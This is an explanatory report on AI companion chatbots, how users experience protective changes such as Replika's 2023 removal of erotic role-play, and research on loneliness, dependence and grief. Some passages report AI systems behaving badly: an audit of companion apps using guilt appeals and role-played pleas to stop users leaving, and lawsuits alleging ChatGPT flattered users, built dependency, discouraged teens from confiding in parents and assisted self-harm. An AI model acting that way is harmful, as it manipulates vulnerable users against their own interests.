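# How users of AI companions experience and resist protective interventions

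## AI companions and the measures meant to protect their users

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its company sold it for that purpose. Some apps are mainly for companionship. Replika gives each user a customisable character to befriend or date, and Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to those made by others. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika has more than 30 million registered users and that Character.AI had about 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024. Other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% use them for support or advice.

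Lawmakers have had to decide which chatbots count as companions. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on "companion chatbots", covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) that it excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how it is marketed, it could also cover general assistants. New York had passed a similar law earlier that year, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's was the first with protections specifically for young people.

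Laws like these call for protective interventions, which are changes, limits, warnings or removals whose stated purpose is to keep users safe. Companies also introduce them unprompted. Many users react badly. Do and colleagues point out that when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, the loss of access itself caused some users great distress. But people also mourn companions lost to a bankruptcy or a routine upgrade, so one can infer little about why a company acted from how strongly users react. Do and colleagues use the broader term "disruption" for any platform change, whatever its purpose, that alters or ends an ongoing relationship with an AI companion.

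### The parts of a companion

An AI companion consists of four parts that the user experiences as one. The persona is the named character, with its own personality and a history shared with the user. The underlying model is the language model that writes the persona's replies. Memory is what the service has stored from earlier conversations, and the platform is the app or website, with its filters, prices and rules.

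In a typical system, each time the user sends a message, the platform sends the model the persona's description, some of the stored memory and the most recent exchanges, and the model writes the next reply. The model itself does not learn about the user as they talk. The companion's continuity comes from the text the platform sends and from the model's writing style, so if a company replaces the model but keeps the name and chat history, the user may still feel that someone else is answering.

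Do and colleagues collected cases of each part changing while others stayed the same. Character.AI deleted personas based on copyrighted characters but kept the rest of the platform running. After it introduced a new underlying model, PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters they knew had become repetitive and no longer had their old personalities. Chai, another companion app, tested showing only the last 14 days of chat history, and users objected that they returned to older conversations to continue them. When the Soulmate app closed, users lost the whole platform at once, though some tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere.

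Sometimes the platform does not control the model. Janitor AI, a role-play service, lost a connection to an outside supplier's model because of the supplier's terms.

Many ChatGPT users described the model itself, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as a friend rather than as the software behind a character. Do and colleagues therefore classed its removal as the withdrawal of a companion rather than as a change of model. This seems right, because the relationship depends on what the user recognises and talks to, which here was the model. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, use the term "zombie AI" for the opposite situation, in which the service remains available but its personality or responsiveness changes substantially.

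### Attachment, dependence, addiction and grief

Public debate about AI companions often conflates several psychological states. Attachment is an emotional bond, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that a bond with an AI can be meaningful without damaging a person's well-being or independence. Emotional dependence means relying on the companion to cope with daily life and finding it hard to reduce that reliance. Addiction-like use goes further, involving preoccupation, loss of control and distress when cutting down. Grief is the reaction to losing a companion after a bond has formed, and a person can grieve without having been dependent.

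None of these is currently a clinical diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues say that "generative AI addiction" has no formal diagnostic status, and they distinguish it from recognised conditions such as internet gaming disorder. Grief is an ordinary human response. Psychiatry recognises prolonged grief disorder, but its criteria require the death of a person, so losing a chatbot would not qualify however long the mourning lasted.

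Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure storytelling. Three to five annotators read each history and marked any of 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to overreliance, which the team defines as reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that undermines the person's autonomy. The annotators separately marked harms they could trace to the relationship with the AI. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm appeared in 10.5%.

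The first figure is easy to over-interpret because the most common behaviour, found in 58 of the 72 histories with any marked behaviour, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which an app sold as a friend encourages. One user, for example, asked it for a story about its life as a spy. Annotators found compulsive return to the chatbot only once, and five histories accounted for about 61% of marked messages. This suggests that a few people were heavily involved, while many more used the product much as it was designed to be used. Because the donors were adult volunteers, the study cannot show whether the same holds for teenagers, who are regulators' main concern.

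These distinctions matter for interpreting the distress that follows a change, because distress alone does not show its cause. If a companion disappears and its user breaks down, an observer who sees withdrawal from an addiction will conclude that the company should have acted sooner, while one who sees bereavement will conclude that the company did the damage. Kelly and colleagues add two less dramatic possibilities: an old depression may have returned, or the person may have lost a support that was working.

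### The harms that prompted intervention

Pressure on companies to act grew after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. He died by suicide in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrawn from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. The legal news service JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that she sued in October 2024 and that the court dismissed the case in January 2026, after the parties had agreed to settle. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026), and the settlement did not determine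 what part the chatbot had played in his death.

General assistants have since faced similar attacks. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Parts of the suits, such as those on AI agents that hacked other companies, do not concern companionship.

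The allegation most relevant here is that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. As evidence, the states cite some models' flattery and imitation of human feeling. Arizona adds that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has built-in protections for children and that it will keep improving them. It had released a version for teenagers in August, and the allegations may all concern earlier events, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

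The courts have yet to test these allegations, but they show why protective measures are hard to design. Many people want warmth and emotional expressiveness from a companion, so a company that removes these traits to prevent dependency also takes away something its users came for.

### Thirty disruptions and the reasons for them

Most studies of changed or discontinued companions cover only one event. Do and colleagues compiled 30 events that took place on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and sorted them into six non-overlapping types according to what changed.

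| What changed | Example | Events | With a safety or regulatory reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion or the whole service disappeared | Soulmate shut down | 11 | 5 |
| The underlying model changed | Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The company removed a feature | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 | 1 |
| Users could talk less, or keep less of what they said | Chai limited visible history to 14 days | 7 | 2 |
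| The company narrowed what users could talk about | ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to a different model | 5 | 5 |
| One way of reaching the companion closed | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store | 2 | 1 |

In the ChatGPT example, known as safety routing, the system automatically sends messages that suggest emotional distress to a more cautious model. Erotic role-play (ERP) is acting out sexual or romantic scenes in text.

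The researchers coded the reasons for these events separately, using company announcements and news coverage. Safety or regulation accounted for 15 of the 30 events, commercial or organisational circumstances for 11, and ordinary product development for five; one event had two reasons. Every restriction on what users could talk about came from safety or regulation, so a companion's sudden refusal to flirt probably reflects a safety rule. Five of the seven cuts to how much users could talk, or keep, had commercial causes, so a message cap is probably a business decision.

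However, the figure of one half overstates the share of protective interventions, because the safety category also includes copyright claims, app-store policies and suppliers' terms. For example, Character.AI deleted copyrighted personas to protect itself against rights-holders, which did not make users safer.

The way Do and colleagues selected events also limits what anyone can conclude from their list. They searched Google Play for companion apps and for general apps that allow open-ended chat, and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They then searched Google and Google News for each name together with words such as "update", "ban" and "shut down". They searched separately for services that had closed and so were no longer in the store. An event qualified if the platform had initiated it, it affected people who already had a relationship with the AI, and an official statement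 or news report documented it. Unless users had lost the companion altogether, the researchers also required evidence that they had reacted badly.

That last condition excludes trivial updates, but also any safety measure that users accepted without complaint. The list therefore cannot show how often protective changes provoke a backlash. Do and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrepresent controversial events, and describe their search as exploratory. The list is useful for identifying the kinds of disruption that happen, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common each kind is. The same limit applies to their later finding that expressions of anxiety and stress rose on Reddit after such events.

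### The main episodes

A few episodes have drawn most of the attention. China's rules are not themselves a disruption as Do and colleagues use the term, because they come from a government, but a company that changed its product to comply with them would cause one.

| Date | Episode | Protective in purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removes erotic role-play | Yes, at least in part: regulatory pressure and safety concerns |
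| 2023 | Soulmate shuts down | No: organisational changes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT on releasing GPT-5 | No: product upgrade |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI announces and then enforces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Yes |
| 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | No, by its stated purpose: retirement of an older model |
| 2026 | China introduces rules on AI companions | Yes |

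The right-hand column lists the purposes companies state, and companies have reasons to state some purposes and not others. When Character.AI announced its restriction on minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers. Futurism pointed out that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits then pending against the company. A measure can be meant both to protect children and to protect the company from further lawsuits, but the second motive gives users who dislike the measure a reason to doubt that it was imposed for their sake.

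## What users gain, and how well the gains are established

Whether a restriction leaves users better off depends partly on what it takes away. Users readily describe the benefits of AI companions, but researchers have only recently begun to test those accounts in controlled trials.

### What users report

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI. They collected 1,506 top-ranked posts from the forum's start in December 2024 to August 2025, and had a language model label each one for benefits, harms and other features. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% of posts, constant availability in 11.9%, a safe place to express feelings in 9.9%, and freedom from judgement in 5.0%. In 4.2%, the writer credited the companion with help through a crisis.

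These percentages are shares of all posts, many of which were about other things, such as pictures of couples or technical problems, so the first figure does not mean that only one user in eight felt less lonely. About 31% of posts gave some indication of the companion's overall effect on the writer's life. Most of those were positive: 25.4% of all posts described a clear net benefit, 3.0% a net harm and 2.4% a mixture.

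That ratio probably makes the companions look better than they are. Forum members welcome favourable accounts, the sample contains only the forum's most popular posts, and people who gave up on a companion have little reason to stay. The labels are also rough, since those from a second language model given the same task agreed only moderately with the first model's. The figures are more useful for learning which benefits people name than for estimating how many people experience them.

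Individual posts can be more informative than the totals. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote about constantly looking for signs of hostility when talking to people, which was exhausting. The member stopped doing this with the companion and had more energy left for human friends. The claim that companions give disabled or isolated people company they would otherwise lack rests largely on testimony of this kind, which makes the benefit credible but gives little idea of how common it is.

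Some people use companions to prepare for human contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18% had practised social interactions with a companion and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. It also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Some may have misjudged what helped them, but anyone proposing to take such an app away has to consider that it may have helped others as they described.

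Estimates of how many users seek companionship depend on the measure. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. When asked to choose one main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words. Of the respondents, 237 also donated their chats. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions, although some of that may have been part of a story rather than the user's own life. Many people who came for entertainment seem to have found companionship as well.

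### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested the most common claim. In one experiment, they randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The team built the companion, a chatbot called Jessie, on a version of GPT-3. The effect size, d, is the change as a fraction of the ordinary spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

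| How participants spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to the same chatbot, believing it human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (loneliness rose) |

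The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human conversation partner did, but that partner was a stranger from the same recruitment site, so the result does not show that a chatbot matches a friend. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question, though the results held when those people were included. Loneliness fell by about seven points in the companion group of 54 people and three points in the YouTube group of 37, so the companion's advantage over YouTube is less certain than the drop in loneliness.

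Participants also expected to feel lonelier after using the companion than they later reported feeling. People who have never used a companion may therefore underrate what it offers, though participants made the same error about YouTube.

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a more capable version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot group's average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. After their sessions, they were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, at least as quickly in the comparison group. The relief from the daily sessions did not build up, and De Freitas's later review describes it as acute rather than durable.

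Twenty minutes of conversation and questions involves much more activity than a 90-second survey, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the companion from the effect of having something to do. De Freitas and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Jessie was caring and friendly, a general assistant was formal and task-focused, and a basic tool handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the basic tool. The difference between Jessie and the assistant had an effect size of 0.38.

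The researchers attribute most of that difference to feeling heard, the sense that someone has understood you and received what you said with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale, Jessie scored 70.6 for this and the assistant 24.9. In the team's statistical model, feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than perceived competence did. However, the experiment didn't vary feeling heard on its own. Jessie also had a human name, while every message from the assistant was labelled as AI-generated. The experiment does establish that a company could lose most of the relief by making the same model's manner formal.

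### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and checked daily screenshots to confirm that people had done the task. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect of the activity on their relationships. The Replika users expressed more desire for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

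This is compatible with the earlier experiments. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, whereas Guingrich and Graziano used weekly surveys about people's social lives in general. Word games are also a more demanding comparison than doing nothing, because a daily puzzle provides some structure and reward. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would usually miss an effect as small as 0.2. Its results still make a large general benefit or harm unlikely.

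Four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. This counts against the idea that companions are habit-forming for anyone who tries them, but it is weak evidence about people who sought one out.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the concern that an assigned chatbot is too artificial to produce the effects of a chosen companion. In the study, 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. People with no previous companion might not respond in the same way.

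The largest of these trials comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of daily conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. The conversations used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and the topics were personal, non-personal or open. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of conversation but cannot show how people would have fared without any. The first version of the paper reported a slight fall in loneliness over the month, but Guingrich and Graziano point out that this could reflect a trend in the wider population.

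In a revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no main effect of the assigned voice or topic on the outcomes they measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the first version, these included more loneliness, less time with other people and more emotional dependence, although the associations were very small, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.06.

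De Freitas reviews two newer trials with differing results. Li, Folk and colleagues found that daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions, so the comparison may have somewhat favored the human peers. Cachia and colleagues, a team that included De Freitas, gave college students a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks. These students reported less loneliness, better well-being and a stronger connection to their university than students who did not receive the app. The last finding is some of the better evidence that a companion can support human ties, but it concerns an app meant to improve well-being, and comparing an app with no app is a weaker test than comparing it with word games.

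### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the worse outcomes of heavy users don't establish that chatbots make people lonely. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night and feel lonelier at the end of the month, and the data would look the same as if the talking had caused the loneliness.

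Heavy users could look worse off even if the chatbot were helping them, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain, on average, than people who do not. In the survey of student Replika users, about 90% were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations, yet some respondents credited the app with stopping suicidal thoughts. Cause may also run in both directions, with loneliness leading someone to the companion and evenings with the companion leaving less time for meeting people.

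Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that the kind of use matters more than the amount. Overall, heavier use of Character.AI was associated with higher well-being, but using it mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48), especially among people who used the chatbot intensively or disclosed a great deal to it. People with fewer close contacts offline were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot. The well-being score also included loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who lacked human company would tend to score lower even before they started using it.

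Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether companions make up for missing friends. If companions did, having a small social network should be less damaging for people who used the chatbot as a companion. The researchers found no evidence of this, but the test was weak because only about 130 respondents named companionship as their main use.

Following the same people over time can show whether heavy use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. De Freitas counts a 12-month study of this kind by Folk and Dunn among the strongest work supporting the worry that companions worsen social skills or replace human contact, but notes that it has no comparison group without AI. A bereavement or depression could also cause first the heavy use and then the loneliness. A better test would recruit people who already want a companion and make a random half wait for one.

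### Who seems to benefit

Average results don't show whether some users gain a great deal while others gain nothing. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for such differences among 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes. Using latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI mainly as a useful object to people who felt an intimate bond with it.

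The closer the bond, the more the relationship satisfied the need for relatedness, which is the sense of being cared for, close to someone and part of something. Loneliness barely differed between the profiles, so a person can apparently feel cared for by an AI and remain about as lonely in general as someone who uses it as a tool. Contrary to stereotype, deeply attached users did not necessarily believe that the AI had a mind, and they also had practical reasons for using it. Since the data come from a single survey, they cannot show whether the bond produced the feeling of relatedness or whether people who bond easily report more of it.

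In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, loneliness at the start also did not predict how humanlike people found Replika, but wanting company did (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who saw it as more humanlike also reported more benefit to their relationships with family and friends, and this correlation had reached 0.71 by the last day. But their scores on a separate 18-item measure of social health showed no relation to how humanlike they found the chatbot. Either they noticed improvements that the scale did not measure, or they felt better about relationships that had not changed much.

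The researchers also compared 31 psychologically vulnerable participants with 47 less vulnerable ones and found no difference in the size of the social effects they reported. This weakens the assumption that vulnerable users as a class respond differently, but it does not establish whether companions are safe for them, because the groups were small and an average is a poor measure of rare crises.

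The most engaged users tend to give the most favourable answers when asked what the companion has done for them. But when Zhang and colleagues asked about life as a whole, people who sought companionship intensively and confided a lot gave less favourable answers. The two findings come from different groups and could both be accurate, since people with difficult lives may get the most from a companion and still be worse off than average.

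Some users benefit little or stop benefiting. A few r/MyBoyfriendIsAI members wrote that affectionate phrases had become predictable and hollow, or that they felt ashamed and empty when reminded that they could not touch the companion. Such accounts are probably less common in the forum than among users overall.

### Benefiting and depending at the same time

In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the most frequently reported harm was emotional dependency or addiction, which appeared in 9.5% of posts, while avoidance of real relationships appeared in 4.3%. Reports of net benefit in the same forum still outnumbered reports of net harm by about eight to one. One member described panic at the thought of losing the companion, said this might be emotional dependency, and did not mind. Another said a companion had helped more than any therapist, and added, "I need him." An earlier typology of chatbot users, listed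 by Sahandi and Banks, includes a group called "Fulfilled Dependent".

A companion can relieve loneliness and still make a user dependent on it. In the week-long experiment, each day's conversation relieved loneliness for a while. Someone who gets reliable relief, at any hour and without troubling anyone, has a good reason to go back. After months of this, they may have stopped using other ways of coping, and cutting down becomes hard even though every conversation still helps. The dependence may do little harm while the companion stays available, and become obvious only when a company changes the companion.

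Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe what may be an early step in that process. They report that after four weeks of daily personal conversations with an AI, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial showed a 10.3% drop in their preference for discussing personal issues with humans and an 11.6% rise in their preference for discussing them with AI. Open-ended conversations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, and non-personal ones produced almost none. Participants were randomly assigned their topics, so this is better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness.

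The shift is still not evidence of dependence. People who find that a chatbot is good at something may sensibly say they would use it again, and their stated preference may not match what they do after a bad day. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversations became more attached to them but no more dependent. The size of the shift is still notable, because participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were using an ordinary assistant for as little as five minutes a day.

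Continued use also doesn't prove continued benefit, because companies can encourage it by other means. De Freitas cites an audit that found five major companion apps responding to some users' goodbyes with manipulation, including guilt appeals and role-played attempts to stop them from leaving. In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics made people stay longer. An app's usage figures therefore include both people who return because it helps and people who find it awkward to leave.

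Users who call themselves dependent may not mean what researchers' scales measure. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four considered themselves dependent but did not score as dependent on existing scales. By dependence they mostly meant constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and few used chatbots much to manage their feelings. Estimates of how many people are dependent could therefore differ widely between studies that accept users' own descriptions and studies that apply scales adapted from addiction research. Neither approach is clearly the right measure of emotional dependence on a companion.

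Short-term relief and long-term benefit need separate measurements. To measure relief, researchers can ask how lonely someone feels just before and just after a conversation. To measure long-term benefit, they need to ask again weeks or months later, when the person has not just been chatting, and compare the answers with those of similar people who had no companion. They also need to find out whether the person sees friends more or less often and how they cope on a day without the app. A companion that soothed someone every night while that person gradually stopped calling friends would score well on relief but badly on long-term benefit. One that helped a shy person rehearse difficult conversations might score badly on relief because the practice was uncomfortable, yet score well on long-term benefit if it made later meetings easier.

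The trials so far have lasted only days or weeks. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 29.9% of posts came from people who had used a companion for more than six months. The trials provide the least evidence about how companions have affected these long-term users, who have the most to lose if their companions change.

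## Why a software change can feel like losing someone

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing media reports that the app gave minors and emotionally fragile people access to sexual content. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the authority said Replika had no age check and asked new users only for a name, an email account and a gender. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

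At about the same time, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. Companions that had flirted back now answered sexual messages with stock phrases such as "let's change the subject". The feature had been part of the paid subscription, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

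Tong (2023) interviewed some of these users for the Reuters article *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Travis Butterworth, a leathermaker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. After the change, he described Lily Rose as "a shell of her former self". Sometimes he saw glimpses of the old personality before the replies turned cold again. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, felt that the company had "lobotomized" his Replika and said the person he knew was gone.

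On 12 February, Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay", in a statement reproduced in giovanh's blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023). Users were so upset that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, Tong reported. She said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later did not get the option.

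It is still unclear how far the Italian order caused the removal. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, and the timing supports them. Kuyda told Tong that neither the order nor investors had anything to do with it, and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. According to The Decoder's *replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, she said the filters had been in development long before the order. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company already developing filters might release them early when a regulator threatens a fine. The order did not require Replika to change what adults outside Italy could do, but The Decoder pointed out that it could have been extended to the rest of Europe.

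Replika's earlier business decisions made the safety explanation harder for users to accept. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this, saying that Replika had never promised adult content and that users had found ways to get it, but she acknowledged that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures.

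### From changed replies to a lost companion

Replika users reacted as if the company had deleted their companions, although it had not. To explain this reaction, De Freitas and colleagues drew on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person. In a study by Strohminger and Nichols, participants imagined a pill that permanently altered one aspect of a person's mind. They were most likely to say the pill had produced a completely different person if it changed morality, followed by personality, memories, desires and perception. Other studies found that people perceive a greater break in identity when a change affects their own relationship with the person. If people judge AI companions the same way, how a companion treats its user should matter more than whether it keeps its name and face.

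The researchers proposed that when a company changes how a companion behaves towards a user, the user concludes that it is no longer the same individual, which they call identity discontinuity. In their account, the user then mourns the original companion and values the new one less, which may lead to demands for a refund or a petition to bring the original back. They expected users who had invested more money or effort in the relationship to mourn more. They also expected that a way to restore the original would stop users from perceiving a discontinuity.

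The researchers began with 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, taken from every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name, and used software to classify each post's emotional tone.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | After 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a mental health concern | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
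| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Refunds came up about five times as often as mental health, though the researchers found mental health concerns by searching for set phrases such as "I feel alone", which would miss people who described their distress differently. Posts classified as joyful also increased, mainly because people were joking, sharing ways around the filter or remembering how their companions used to be. The comparison has no control group. It also divides the posts at the date of the Italian order, so some of the fear it detected may have been about regulators banning the app.

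A newer version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analyses 54,861 posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before and after a major update to each product. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) in the Harvard Gazette, negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. The daily averages in the earlier paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38% for Replika. The two versions therefore agree on the share of negative Replika posts after the update but not before it, and the size of the increase depends heavily on which starting figure is used.

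The loss of sexual role-play alone probably does not explain Replika users' reaction. ChatGPT's GPT-5 update did not end an erotic feature, yet users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas told Boles that nobody knows how much of the effect comes from users' characteristics, such as having fewer friends offline, and how much from the apps' design.

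The team then surveyed 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the change. On 100-point scales, each extra point of agreement that the companion was "not the same Replika" went with 0.67 more points of agreement that the user had mourned the original, 0.64 more that they wanted a refund, and 0.43 more that the earlier conversations had been more valuable. This fits the proposed chain, but the survey questions may have encouraged the pattern because they used the phrase "my original Replika", which implies that there was a different one after the change.

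This objection applies less to the respondents' own comments. Two raters found that 47% of comments described a break in identity, 43% said the changed companion was worth less, and 28% expressed mourning. Of the comments about identity, 56% described what seemed to be a completely different AI and 36% a less drastic change.

By the time of the survey in late April, 81% of respondents had already restored their original companion. They still reported strong feelings about the weeks without it, so getting a companion back does not seem to make people forget the loss.

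### How close the bond is

Users may grieve for a companion because they feel closer to it than to most people. De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 people from Replika forums to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika. But people with few or disappointing friendships may be more likely to join a Replika forum, so the result could reflect weak friendships as well as a strong bond with the app.

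In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined that seven things they valued had ceased to exist: their companion, a pet, a car, an app, a brand, a voice assistant and a game character. The researchers asked about disappointment before mourning so that users would not report mere disappointment as mourning. Users expected to mourn Replika more than inanimate products. But how often they interacted with something accounted for about 17% of the variation in expected mourning, while the kind of thing it was accounted for about 6%. Frequent contact may therefore explain a good part of the grief. Users were also predicting their reactions to an imaginary loss, and people can be poor judges of how they will feel.

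Surveys cannot establish that a change in a companion causes the sense of loss, so the researchers also ran experiments with users of various companion apps. They report that changes such as a companion becoming colder can cause users to perceive a new identity and feel a sense of loss, and that the option to return to the original helps prevent that perception. Their theory also implies that an improvement could upset users. For example, an upgrade that lets a companion interact meaningfully with several people adds a capability but could make the relationship feel less personal.

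Rejection, rather than identity discontinuity, could explain the sense of loss. Someone whose partner abruptly refuses all intimacy may be hurt without thinking that the partner has become a different person. The two are hard to separate in the survey because respondents who thought their Replika was no longer the same also tended to find it cold (a correlation of 0.61). Some said it reminded them of past abusive relationships.

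Users combined the two explanations. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* describes a study of 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner. Almost all of them said the removal had harmed their well-being and their connection to the AI. A 62-year-old man compared it to hearing "let's just be friends" from someone he loved who was also behaving like an entirely different person. Some users became more committed during the restrictions. One man turned to less graphic conversation and ended up loving his Replika more. Another user, who hoped the companion would one day be herself again, changed the relationship to "married" and role-played a wedding.

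### The Soulmate shutdown

Soulmate users lost their companions when the app shut down, not through a change in the companions' personalities. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* reports that users learned of the closure in September 2023, about a week in advance. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most characterised the loss as a death, some metaphorically and others literally. Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, where Banks works, reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

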